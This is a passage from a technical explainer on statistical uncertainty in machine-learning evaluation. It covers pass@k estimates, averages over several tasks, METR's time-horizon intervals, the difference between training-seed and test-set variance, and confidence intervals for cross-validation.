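where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from K. With 10 attempts, 3 successes and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%.

If the model's true chance of success per attempt is 30%, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%. The counting formula's estimates average exactly 83.2% over all possible sets of ten attempts. Putting the observed success rate in place of the true chance also gives 83.2% when the observed rate is 30%. But the observed rate varies from one set of attempts to another, and the estimates computed this way average only 76.0%.

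The analyst computes this estimate for each question, averages the estimates, and calculates the standard error from their spread, as for any other mean.

Here too, pass@5 has to be calculated for each question before averaging. Suppose a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half. Its accuracy is 50%, and so is its pass@5, because extra attempts don't help. Putting the overall accuracy into the shortcut would give 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

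### Averages over several tasks

Developers often average a model's accuracy over several tasks to get one headline number. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, work through this for the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a set of image tasks. If wⱼ is the weight of task j and the tasks use separate test examples, the variances add up as they do across strata:

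Var(weighted average) = Σ wⱼ² × SEⱼ²

Their bootstrap does the same job by drawing examples with replacement within each task and recomputing the average.

The smallest task can dominate this sum. In their example, two models answer 200 questions on one task, 10,000 on a second and 20,000 on a third. Model A gets half right on every task. Model B does the same on the two large tasks but gets 115 of the 200 right on the small one. With the tasks weighted equally, B leads by 2.5 points, and the bootstrap interval for the lead is −1.0 to 5.9 points. By the formula above, the small task contributes about 97% of the variance, although it has under 1% of the questions.

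Longjohn and colleagues suggest a Bayesian hierarchical model, which can use prior information to steady the scores on small tasks. In the example, this method gives an interval of 0.3 to 2.1 points for B's lead, which correctly indicates that B is better. But this result depends on the prior, which carries about as much weight as 4,000 questions on each task and favors B from the start, since it is centered on 50% for A and 52.5% for B. With an equally strong prior centered on 50% for both, the interval would be about −0.7 to 1.0 and would include zero. The method is sound, but an analyst who uses a prior this strong should show how the answer changes without it.

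Longjohn and colleagues plot 83.4% intervals for the VTAB models instead of 95% ones, following a 1995 suggestion by the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and Michael Healy. Two such intervals stop overlapping at about the point where the difference between the models becomes significant at the 5% level. This assumes that the models are independent and have similar standard errors, so the intervals for the differences themselves, which the researchers also report, are better for comparing models.

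All these intervals are about these tasks. Resampling examples within each task shows how the average would vary with other images or questions of the same kinds, but the list of tasks never changes. Readers who take the average as a measure of general ability also need to know how it would vary with other tasks that the designers might have chosen. For that, each task's score is one data point:

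standard error for other tasks = (standard deviation of the task scores) / √(number of tasks)

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with 1,000 questions each, the model averages 80%, each task score has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the task scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. For performance on these ten tasks, the standard error of the average is 1.2/√10, or 0.4 points, and the interval is 79.3% to 80.7%. For performance on tasks in general, the standard error is 12/√10, or 3.8 points, and the interval is 71.4% to 88.6%, using the t-multiplier for ten data points. The sample size for this second interval is the number of tasks, which is ten, rather than the 10,000 questions.

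The second interval also assumes that the ten tasks resemble a random draw from some wider collection, which is rarely true.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon estimates combine nearly all of these difficulties. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve gives an AI agent a 50% chance of success. A March 2026 analysis by METR (2026) sets out the curve. For a task that takes a person time t,

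chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers separately for each AI model, using about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model typically attempts a task six to eight times, and tasks in large families get less weight.

The three-level bootstrap draws families with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task, and refits the curve. Because it resamples tasks, its interval, unlike the VTAB intervals, includes the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, which is a large part of the total. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. We would therefore learn little about how it would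 do on new tasks from rerunning the same ones.

The resulting intervals are very wide. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for that model's successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the intervals widen as models approach the top of the benchmark. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and few remain. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours comes entirely from extending the curve past the data.

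Newer models have made this worse. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its page in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

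The horizon comes from a curve, so it can respond to individual results in ways that an average never would. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the same model's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because they included a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it did very well.

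The bootstrap doesn't capture uncertainty from the choice of curve, because it refits the same curve every time. METR tried several reasonable alternatives, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI models is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The human times are also uncertain. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%, while estimates of how fast the horizons double changed by less than 10%.

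METR considers task selection the most important source of uncertainty, and notes that reasonable changes to the analysis generally produce estimates inside the published intervals. This is somewhat reassuring, but the intervals are wide enough that even sizable changes could stay inside them. Updating the tasks also showed how much the results depend on how the population of tasks is defined, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it released the current set.

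METR says comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models' results are correlated. But it runs the bootstrap independently for each model, so readers can't work out that precision from the published intervals. They would have to resample the raw data, drawing the same families, tasks and numbers of attempts for both models, and record the ratio of the two horizons in each resample.

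## How does test-set uncertainty differ from training variation?

The spam filter's interval of 84.9% to 89.1% describes one fitted model, and retraining would produce another with a slightly different true accuracy. Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in a random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Training variation is how much true performance differs between models that the same procedure produces with different seeds or training data.

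### Two targets

Let r stand for one run of the training procedure, with its own seed and possibly its own training data. Let sᵣᵢ be the score that the model from run r earns on case i. There are two averages that a test might be meant to estimate:

- μᵣ, the average of sᵣᵢ over all cases in the population
- M, the average of μᵣ over all the runs that the procedure could produce

μᵣ is the true performance of one fitted model, and M is the average performance of the procedure. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, note that someone deploying a particular model mostly cares about the error of that model, while a researcher comparing methods may care about the average over training sets. A hospital that buys a finished model needs μᵣ, because its patients will never meet the other models that training might have produced. A paper that recommends a new training method needs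 M, because its readers will train their own models. A company that retrains its filter every month needs μᵣ for this month's filter and M to plan further ahead.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) draw the same distinction for AUC in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*. They point out that M depends on the size of the training set, so a value for M means little unless that size is reported too. They also warn that DeLong's variance formula assumes fixed models and so doesn't account for retraining. The same is true of σ̂/√n, the Wilson interval and McNemar's test.

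### The variance of a mean over several models

To estimate M, researchers train R models and usually test them all on the same n cases. Each score has four parts:

sᵣᵢ = M + tᵣ + cᵢ + gᵣᵢ

Here tᵣ = μᵣ − M is how far model r is above or below the procedure's average. The case effect cᵢ is how much easier case i is than the average case for models from this procedure. The interaction gᵣᵢ is whatever remains, for example when one model correctly classifies an email that most of the others get wrong. It also includes any variation in a model's answers from run to run. The terms tᵣ, cᵢ and gᵣᵢ average zero and are uncorrelated with each other, and their variances are T, C and G.

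Averaging over all Rn scores gives

s̄ = M + t̄ + c̄ + ḡ

There are R independent values of tᵣ, so t̄ has variance T/R. All the models see the same cases, so c̄ is an average of only n values, however many models there are, and its variance is C/n. The interaction has a separate value for each pair of model and case, so ḡ has variance G/(Rn). Adding these gives

Var(s̄) = T/R + C/n + G/(Rn)

Training more models with different seeds reduces the training and interaction terms but not the case term, C/n. Even with unlimited models, the standard error would be √(C/n). Similarly, sampling unlimited answers to the same questions would not reduce the question variance.

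Radiology researchers face the same problem when several doctors read the same set of scans. Chen and Gallas (2010) point out that training runs correspond to the doctors and test cases to the scans.

### Five spam filters, 1,000 emails

Suppose the developers train the filter with five seeds, test all five versions on the same 1,000 emails, and get an average accuracy of 87%. The true accuracies of such filters have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so T is 0.005², or 0.000025. The case variance is 0.09 and the interaction variance is 0.0231. The three terms are:

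- training: 0.000025/5 = 0.000005
- cases: 0.09/1,000 = 0.00009
- interaction: 0.0231/5,000 = 0.0000046

They add up to 0.0000996, so the standard error is 1.0 point.

Many papers would instead report the spread across seeds. The five test scores have a standard deviation of √(T + G/n), or about 0.69 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.3 points, less than a third of the correct one. If the 1,000 emails were unusually easy, all five scores would be too high, and comparing them couldn't reveal it. Even with the wider t-multiplier for five data points, a 95% interval based on this spread would contain M only about 56% of the time.

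| Trained models | Test emails | Full standard error | From the spread across seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.18 points | cannot be computed |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.00 points | 0.31 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.96 points | 0.16 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.95 points | 0.07 points |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.54 points | 0.25 points |

Training 100 models instead of 5 barely changes the full standard error, while quadrupling the number of test emails nearly halves it. Developers can still use the spread across seeds to judge how precisely they know the procedure's average accuracy on these particular 1,000 emails.

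### The reverse mistake

The opposite error is to treat a test-set interval for one model as if it included variation from retraining. Test results from a single model contain no information about T, however large the test set is.

Suppose the developers test one filter on 100,000 emails and get a 95% interval that extends only 0.2 points on each side. If they then retrain with a new seed, the true accuracies of the two filters will typically differ by about 0.7 points (0.5 × √2). The new filter's true accuracy will fall outside the old interval about 77% of the time, even though that interval was correct for the filter they tested.

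This matters most in comparisons. The paired interval for filter A's lead over filter B was 0.3 to 3.7 points, which is good evidence that A is the better filter. But suppose A and B come from different training methods, and the developers want to know which method is better. If each method has a training standard deviation of 0.5 points, each adds 0.000025 to the variance of the lead, which raises the standard error from 0.89 to 1.14 points. The interval becomes −0.2 to 4.2 points, which includes zero.

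More seeds help much more here than they do for a single score, because pairing removes most of the case variance. If D is the variance across cases of the difference between the two methods' average scores, then with R models from each method

Var(difference) = (T_A + T_B)/R + D/n + (G_A + G_B)/(Rn)

If both methods have the interaction variance from the five-seed example, D is about 0.033. Training five models with each method would reduce the standard error from 1.14 points to 0.73.

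Beiden, Maloof and Wagner (2003) made a similar point about statistical pattern recognition in *A general model for finite-sample effects in training and testing*. Their simulations of computer-aided diagnosis showed that the limited training sample is more often the main source of uncertainty when researchers compare algorithms. They also showed that the conventional wisdom, which attributed most of the uncertainty to the test sample, applies only narrowly.

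Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used the crossed formula to plan such a comparison. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of game-playing agent, one with memory and one without, on 30 seeds each, and replayed every trained agent three times on the same maps to separate the interaction between seed and map from the chance in a single replay. Detecting a 10-point gap in final success rates would take about ten pairs of seeds. Researchers in this field often record only whether each run "acquired" the task. Chance in the replays accounted for 76% of the variance in that yes-or-no result, and detecting the same gap with it would take about a hundred pairs.

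Reveron-Fonseca includes the map term only for claims about new maps and says that it cancels when both agents play the same maps. The term does cancel for a claim about those particular maps. For a claim about new maps, it cancels completely only if every map is equally hard for both kinds of agent, relative to each kind's average; otherwise D/n remains.

### Two hundred seeds for each source

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known measurement of these sources of variation. It covers five tasks: classifying small images, marking objects in photographs, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of variation, the researchers trained with 200 different seeds while holding everything else fixed. The experiments took about eight years of computing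 time on a single graphics processor.

Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting parameters generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. The researchers also repeated the search for good hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) 20 times with each of several search methods. On average, repeating the search caused as much variance as the starting parameters, although people who report results from several seeds usually tune only once.

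"Resampling the data" changed both the training set and the test set, because the researchers trained on a bootstrap sample and tested on examples left out of it. On the three classification tasks, the resulting spread was close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the binomial formula for test-set noise alone. The limited number of test examples was therefore probably the largest source of variation, ahead of real differences between models trained on different data.

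The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources as possible between runs, even when repeating the hyperparameter search would take too much computation. This makes individual scores vary more but their average more reliable, because a choice that stays the same in every run affects all the scores together, like the shared test emails, and its effect never averages out. In their experiments, varying more of the sources that take little computation to vary brought the estimate closer to the ideal one, with a fifty-first of the computation.

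### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Test scores can differ between seeds even if all the models are equally good, because the spread across seeds includes the interaction term G/n. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured how much of the spread comes from real differences in model quality. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

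Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points above the average of all runs on the other half. Choosing the best seed would therefore have barely improved performance on new images.

The reason is that the networks made nearly independent errors. In one example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. When errors are independent, a network that happens to be right on some images is no more likely than the other networks to be right on the rest.

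To estimate the real differences, Jordan subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce from the observed variance across seeds. In the notation used here, that is

T̂ = (variance of the test scores across seeds) − Ĝ/n

For the five spam filters, this is 0.0000481 − 0.0000231 = 0.000025, so only about half of the variance between their scores comes from differences in their true performance. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the standard deviation was 0.149 points on the test set but only 0.033 points in true performance.

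Jordan also derives a formula for two-class problems that predicts the spread without any retraining. If models with an average error rate e have equal true performance, the variance of their test scores across seeds is about e/(2n), where n is the number of test cases. The formula assumes that the models are calibrated as a group, meaning, for example, that among the cases that 30% of them label positive, about 30% are positive. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test cases, the predicted standard deviation is 0.7 points. If a paper reports that spread across seeds on such a test, readers have no reason to think that any seed is better than another.

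The pattern has exceptions. Jordan adapted two sizes of the language model BERT to a paraphrase task 1,000 times each. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the standard deviation of its true performance was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some runs were truly much better than others. Trying several seeds makes sense in such a case if developers choose among them on separate validation data. Networks that stopped training early also differed in true performance, as did fully trained networks when the test images came from a different population. Among 1,000 networks trained on ordinary photographs, the standard deviation of true performance was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Low training variation on the original test set therefore does not guarantee low variation after deployment.

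Wang used another method to look for real differences between seeds, comparing pairs of language models that differed only in their training seed. If the models are equally good, a paired test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of pairs. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, more than 5% of pairs differed significantly. Fewer than 5% did on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage.

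The excess on Natural Questions suggests real training variation. With a training standard deviation of 0.5 points, about 17% of spam-filter pairs would differ significantly. The shortfall on HellaSwag is harder to explain, but it may be partly chance, because pairs that share a model aren't independent. Wang concludes that variation between training seeds shouldn't replace the usual statistical standard, since this variation can be larger or smaller than test-set noise would predict and doesn't account for the choice of questions.

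### Seeds in language-model training

Training a large language model even once is expensive, so most of the evidence on training variation comes from small models or a few runs. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Training was generally very consistent across seeds, but a few runs were clear outliers. A study with two or three seeds would often miss such runs and so underestimate the spread.

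The starting parameters and the data order seem to contribute about equally to variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Standard deviations from five runs are too imprecise to rule that out, but the result fits earlier findings that any small disturbance to training produces most of the possible variation.

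Results for larger models depend heavily on the benchmark:

- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when all the runs saw the data in the same order, although HellaSwag was relatively stable.
- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of training for a 1.6-billion-parameter model on three separate sets of data. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average over ten tasks, but up to 0.9 points for single tasks. The runs shared the first 90% of their training, so these figures are probably too low for complete retraining.
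- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) adapted a pretrained model to various language tasks with five seeds each. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.3 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and 4.3 points on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

These figures are spreads of test scores, so they include both real differences between models and the interaction term. Separating the two requires every model's score on every question. The spreads may differ between tasks partly because the tasks have different numbers of test questions.

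Two studies of "pre-pretraining", in which a language model trains briefly on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, before it sees ordinary text, show why this matters for claims about training methods. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports unexpectedly high variance in the measured gains across three runs of identical set-ups, though one combination of model and artificial language brought consistent improvement. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) also used three seeds. The baseline models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points over a group of tasks, and the gains from pre-pretraining were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with one seed could have reported either that the method helps grammar or that it harms it.

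### Resampling models and cases together

A bootstrap can include both kinds of uncertainty if it resamples the trained models as well as the test cases. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a method, the Multi-Bootstrap, and released 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their seeds. Each round draws 25 models and as many test cases as the test set contains, both with replacement, and averages the chosen models' scores on the chosen cases. To compare two methods that start from the same pretrained models, the analyst uses the same draws of models and test cases for both. If the two sets of models are unrelated, the analyst draws the models separately but uses the same test cases.

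Sellam and colleagues used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT with extra training text in which they had swapped the gendered pronouns. One method added this text at the end of training and the other used it from the start. They measured bias as the correlation between the models' treatment of 60 occupations and the real share of women and men in each. Using the text from the start lowered the correlation by a further 0.064. The p-value depended on what they resampled:

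| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Models only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The improvement looks well established when only the models are resampled. But that result applies to these 60 occupations, and the evidence that it would hold for others is weak.

*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long-term records of people and households, estimated one effect at +0.0037 using five seeds. Averaging the seeds and resampling only the households gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well gave −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the study reported no effect.

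A bootstrap over only five seeds, like one over five clusters, underestimates the variance between models by a fifth on average, so even the wider interval may be somewhat too narrow.

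## Can cross-validation replace a separate test set?

Developers with little labelled data may not want to set any aside for testing. Suppose the spam filter's developers had only 1,000 labelled emails. If they kept 200 for testing, the filter would train on 800, and its measured accuracy would still have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Cross-validation uses every email for both training and testing.

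In K-fold cross-validation, the developers divide the n examples at random into K equal groups, or folds. With ten folds, they train a filter on folds 2 to 10 and test it on fold 1, then train another on everything except fold 2 and test it on fold 2, and so on. They have to repeat any tuning in each round, using only that round's training emails. After ten rounds, every email has an error from a filter that wasn't trained on it. The mean of these n errors, ē, is the cross-validation estimate. The developers then usually train a final filter on all 1,000 emails and use that one.

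The naive interval applies the usual formula, ē ± 1.96 × σ̂/√n, as if the n errors came from a separate test set. With an error rate of 13%, this gives a standard error of 1.06 points, the same as for a real test on 1,000 fresh emails, without the developers giving up any training data. But the formula requires the errors to be independent, which they aren't.

### Why the held-out errors are correlated

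The same filter classifies every email in a fold, so if that filter is poor, their errors tend to rise together. Emails in different folds are classified by different filters, but with ten folds any two filters share 800 of their 900 training emails, and each email that tests one filter also helps train the other nine.

Because the folds are random, three numbers describe all of this: the variance of a single error (a₁), the covariance of two errors in the same fold (a₂), and the covariance of two errors in different folds (a₃). The variance of the estimate is

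Var(ē) = [a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃] / n

For 1,000 emails and ten folds, the variance is 0.001a₁ + 0.099a₂ + 0.9a₃. The naive formula keeps only the first term, but the other two have such large weights that even tiny covariances matter. Here a₁ is 0.113. If a₂ and a₃ were both only 0.0001, a correlation of less than 0.1%, the standard error would rise from 1.06 to 1.46 percentage points.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that a single run doesn't contain enough information to estimate a₂ and a₃. No formula applied to the run's errors gives the right variance on average for every possible distribution of the data.

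The proof uses M, the average error that the procedure would have over all possible datasets. The square of a single error averages a₁ + M², the product of two errors from the same fold averages a₂ + M², and the product of two errors from different folds averages a₃ + M². To get the variance of ē, we have to weight these three averages by 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9 and add them. But the weights add up to 1, so the result is Var(ē) + M², and we can't subtract M² because we don't know M. Squaring ē doesn't help, since ē² also averages Var(ē) + M². One run gives only one value of ē, which isn't enough to measure its spread.

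The theorem does not rule out estimates that are slightly biased but still useful, that rely on assumptions about the learning algorithm, or that use more than one run.

### A correction for repeated random splits

In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction that requires almost no computation. It applies to a variant of cross-validation in which the developers randomly split the data J times, each time training on n_train examples and testing on the remaining n_test. This gives J test errors, with sample variance S². If the errors were independent, the variance of their mean would be S²/J.

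They aren't independent, because the splits reuse the same examples. If each test error has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). The sample variance S² averages only v × (1 − ρ), because correlated results lie closer together than independent ones. Dividing one by the other shows that S² needs a multiplier of

1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

The correlation ρ is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio guess it. They suppose that the error on an example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples were in the training set. The correlation then comes only from the overlap between test sets, and equals n_test/n. With this value, the multiplier becomes

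1/J + n_test/n_train

With 25 splits of 900 training and 100 test emails, the multiplier is 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15, and the corrected standard error is nearly twice the uncorrected one. With 1,000 splits, the corrected standard error is more than ten times the uncorrected one. Without the correction, the developers could make their interval as narrow as they liked by running more splits of the same 1,000 emails.

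The weakness is the guess that ρ equals n_test/n. The choice of training examples affects a model's errors, sometimes a lot, and the formula has no term for this effect. The true correlation can be higher or lower, so the interval can be too narrow or too wide. Bates and colleagues object that corrections of this kind don't address the covariance that causes the problem.

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a more cautious method called "conservative Z". It divides the data into two random halves and runs the whole procedure on each. The halves have no examples in common, so half the squared difference between the two results is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a dataset of that size. They average this estimate over several random divisions. Results from half the data normally vary more than results from all of it, so the interval should tend to be too wide rather than too narrow.

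They tested both methods on 500 samples, each containing 300 images of letters. The uncorrected test for repeated splits gave false alarms far more often than its nominal 10%, while the new methods' false alarm rates were near 10% or slightly below it. Both new methods can also compare two algorithms, using the difference between their errors on each split instead of one algorithm's error.

### Whose error does cross-validation estimate?

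The developers want to know the error of their final filter, but cross-validation never tests that filter. They may hope that if their dataset happens to produce a bad filter, the cross-validation error will be high too.

Bates and colleagues proved that in ordinary least-squares regression, for a given set of inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error if the linear model is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance. Under these assumptions, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals (the differences between the observed and fitted values). The model's true error depends only on the coefficients. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, because adding any linear function of the inputs to the outcomes shifts each held-out prediction by the same amount as its outcome, leaving the held-out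 errors unchanged.

This means that if a second team collected new outcomes for exactly the same inputs and ran cross-validation on them, its estimate would be just as good a guide to the performance of the first team's model as the first team's own estimate.

So cross-validation estimates the procedure's average error more accurately than the fitted model's error. In this setting, the same is true of bootstrap estimates and of a single split followed by refitting on all the data. The difference between the two errors matters when the number of features is a sizable fraction of the number of examples. With few features and a lot of data, the errors are so close that the distinction matters little.

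It is less clear how far this extends beyond least squares. In simulations of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's error. They also found a weak correlation with regularization, which penalizes large coefficients.

### An interval that misses three times too often

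Their main example of a failing interval has 90 observations and 1,000 features, of which only four affect the outcome. Even the best possible classifier would be wrong 20% of the time. They fitted a sparse logistic regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, and computed naive 90% intervals in 1,000 simulated datasets. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The naive variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

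Having ten times as many features as examples is extreme, though common enough in genetics. But the problem also occurred in ordinary linear regression with ten examples per feature, where the naive intervals missed about 50% more often than they should have.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Bates and colleagues' solution is to measure how wrong cross-validation usually is, by trying it on part of the data and checking the answer on the rest:

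1. Divide the data into K folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds to get an error estimate.
3. Train one model on all of those K − 1 folds and find its mean error on the fold set aside.
4. Record the squared gap between the two results. Also record the sampling variance of the second result, which is the variance of the errors in the fold set aside divided by the fold's size.
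5. Repeat this with each fold set aside in turn, and then for many random divisions into folds.
6. Subtract the average sampling variance from the average squared gap.

The subtraction is needed because the mean error on the fold set aside is itself a noisy measurement, and that noise would create some gap even if cross-validation were perfect. Subtracting the noise's contribution leaves the mean squared error of cross-validation as an estimate of the fitted model's error.

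Suppose ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples gives a classifier an error rate of about 28%. The squared gaps average 0.0030, and the sampling variance for a fold of 100 is 0.0020, so the difference is 0.0010. Multiplying by 9/10, to allow for the smaller datasets in the inner runs, gives 0.0009 and a standard error of 3.0 points. The naive standard error is 1.4 points.

Bates and colleagues keep the estimated standard error between the naive standard error and √K times that value. The upper limit is what the standard error would be if the n examples carried only as much information as n/K independent ones, the number in a single fold. They also correct the performance estimate for a small bias, which arises because models in cross-validation train on less data than the final model and so are usually slightly worse.

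The table gives the share of 90% intervals that missed the fitted model's true error. The single split used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

| Data | Examples | Naive | Nested | Single split | Width of nested interval (naive = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 20 features | 100 | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.2 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 1,000 features | 90 | 28% | 13% | 16% | 1.5 |
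| Sparse linear regression, 500 features | 100 | 27% | 5% | 15% | 1.9 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 50 | 24% | 14% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Corn or oats, from radar images | 100 | 12% | 9% | 19% | 1.5 |

Nested cross-validation was closer to 10% in nearly every case, though it still missed too often in the smallest samples. (The second row is a separate run of the example with a 31% miss rate.)

The method can take a lot of computing time. Each division into K folds needs K(K + 1)/2 different model fits, so ten folds and the 200 divisions that Bates and colleagues used require 11,000 fits, compared with ten for ordinary cross-validation. The computation took about ten seconds on a personal computer for their sparse logistic regression, but it would take over a year for a model that takes an hour to train.

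Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, get the same interval from a single fit for a limited class of models. In penalized regression with squared-error loss, the fitted values are a fixed matrix H times the outcomes, so they can calculate what the model would have predicted for an example left out of the fit. When only example i is left out, its held-out residual is its ordinary residual divided by 1 − Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the example's influence on its own prediction. If Hᵢᵢ is 0.2, a residual of 2 becomes 2.5. Cao and Stringer apply the matrix version of this formula to every fold and pair of folds.

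If the number of folds grows with the number of examples, n, the method reduces computation by a factor proportional to n. If the number of folds is fixed, it has no such advantage in theory, though it can still be faster in practice. It doesn't apply to neural networks, decision trees or right-or-wrong scores, so the spam filter's developers would still have to refit the model.

### When the simple interval is valid

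The naive interval has more theoretical support than these failures suggest. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) reviews two sets of results that assume stability, which roughly means that changing one training example barely changes the model's performance.

In 2020, Bayle and colleagues proved that for stable algorithms the coverage of the naive interval approaches its stated level as n grows, if the target is the average true error of the K models fitted during cross-validation. This target removes much of the difficulty because a poor model raises the estimate and the target by the same amount. However, the target describes the error of K models that nobody plans to use.

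Austern and Zhou chose a target closer to what researchers want, the procedure's average error when trained on n − n/K examples. To build their interval, they measure how much the cross-validation estimate changes when one example is replaced. With 500 examples and five folds, this takes about 1,260 model fits. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that the original formula omitted a scaling constant, and that this omission made its intervals about 1.4 times too wide.

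These results describe large samples, so they don't contradict the example with 1,000 features. Bates and colleagues note that stability may fail when the sample is small or there are many features. If the number of features stays fixed while the sample grows, the naive interval eventually reaches the right coverage. In their least-squares simulations with 20 features, that took about 400 examples.

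### Thirteen methods compared

Theory thus supports some methods for large samples, but there is little theory for samples of a few hundred. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested 13 methods on 19 prediction problems with tabular data. For each problem and sample size, they drew 500 separate datasets, computed the intervals, and used another 100,000 examples to find each model's true error almost exactly. The study took more than 135 years of processor time and covered sample sizes from 100 to 10,000, though the slowest methods were tested only on the small ones.

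They first used linear and logistic regression, decision trees and random forests. A method advanced to the next stage if its average coverage was no more than 10 points below 95% and its intervals weren't too wide. They left three problems out of this comparison because every method did badly on them. The datasets for those problems had properties such as extreme outliers, which make squared error very unstable. Coverage improved considerably with a loss that limits the effect of outliers.

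Five methods did well enough to be worth tuning:

- **The Nadeau–Bengio correction** had excellent coverage with 90/10 splits, and its intervals were fairly narrow.
- **Conservative Z** had slightly better coverage and somewhat wider intervals.
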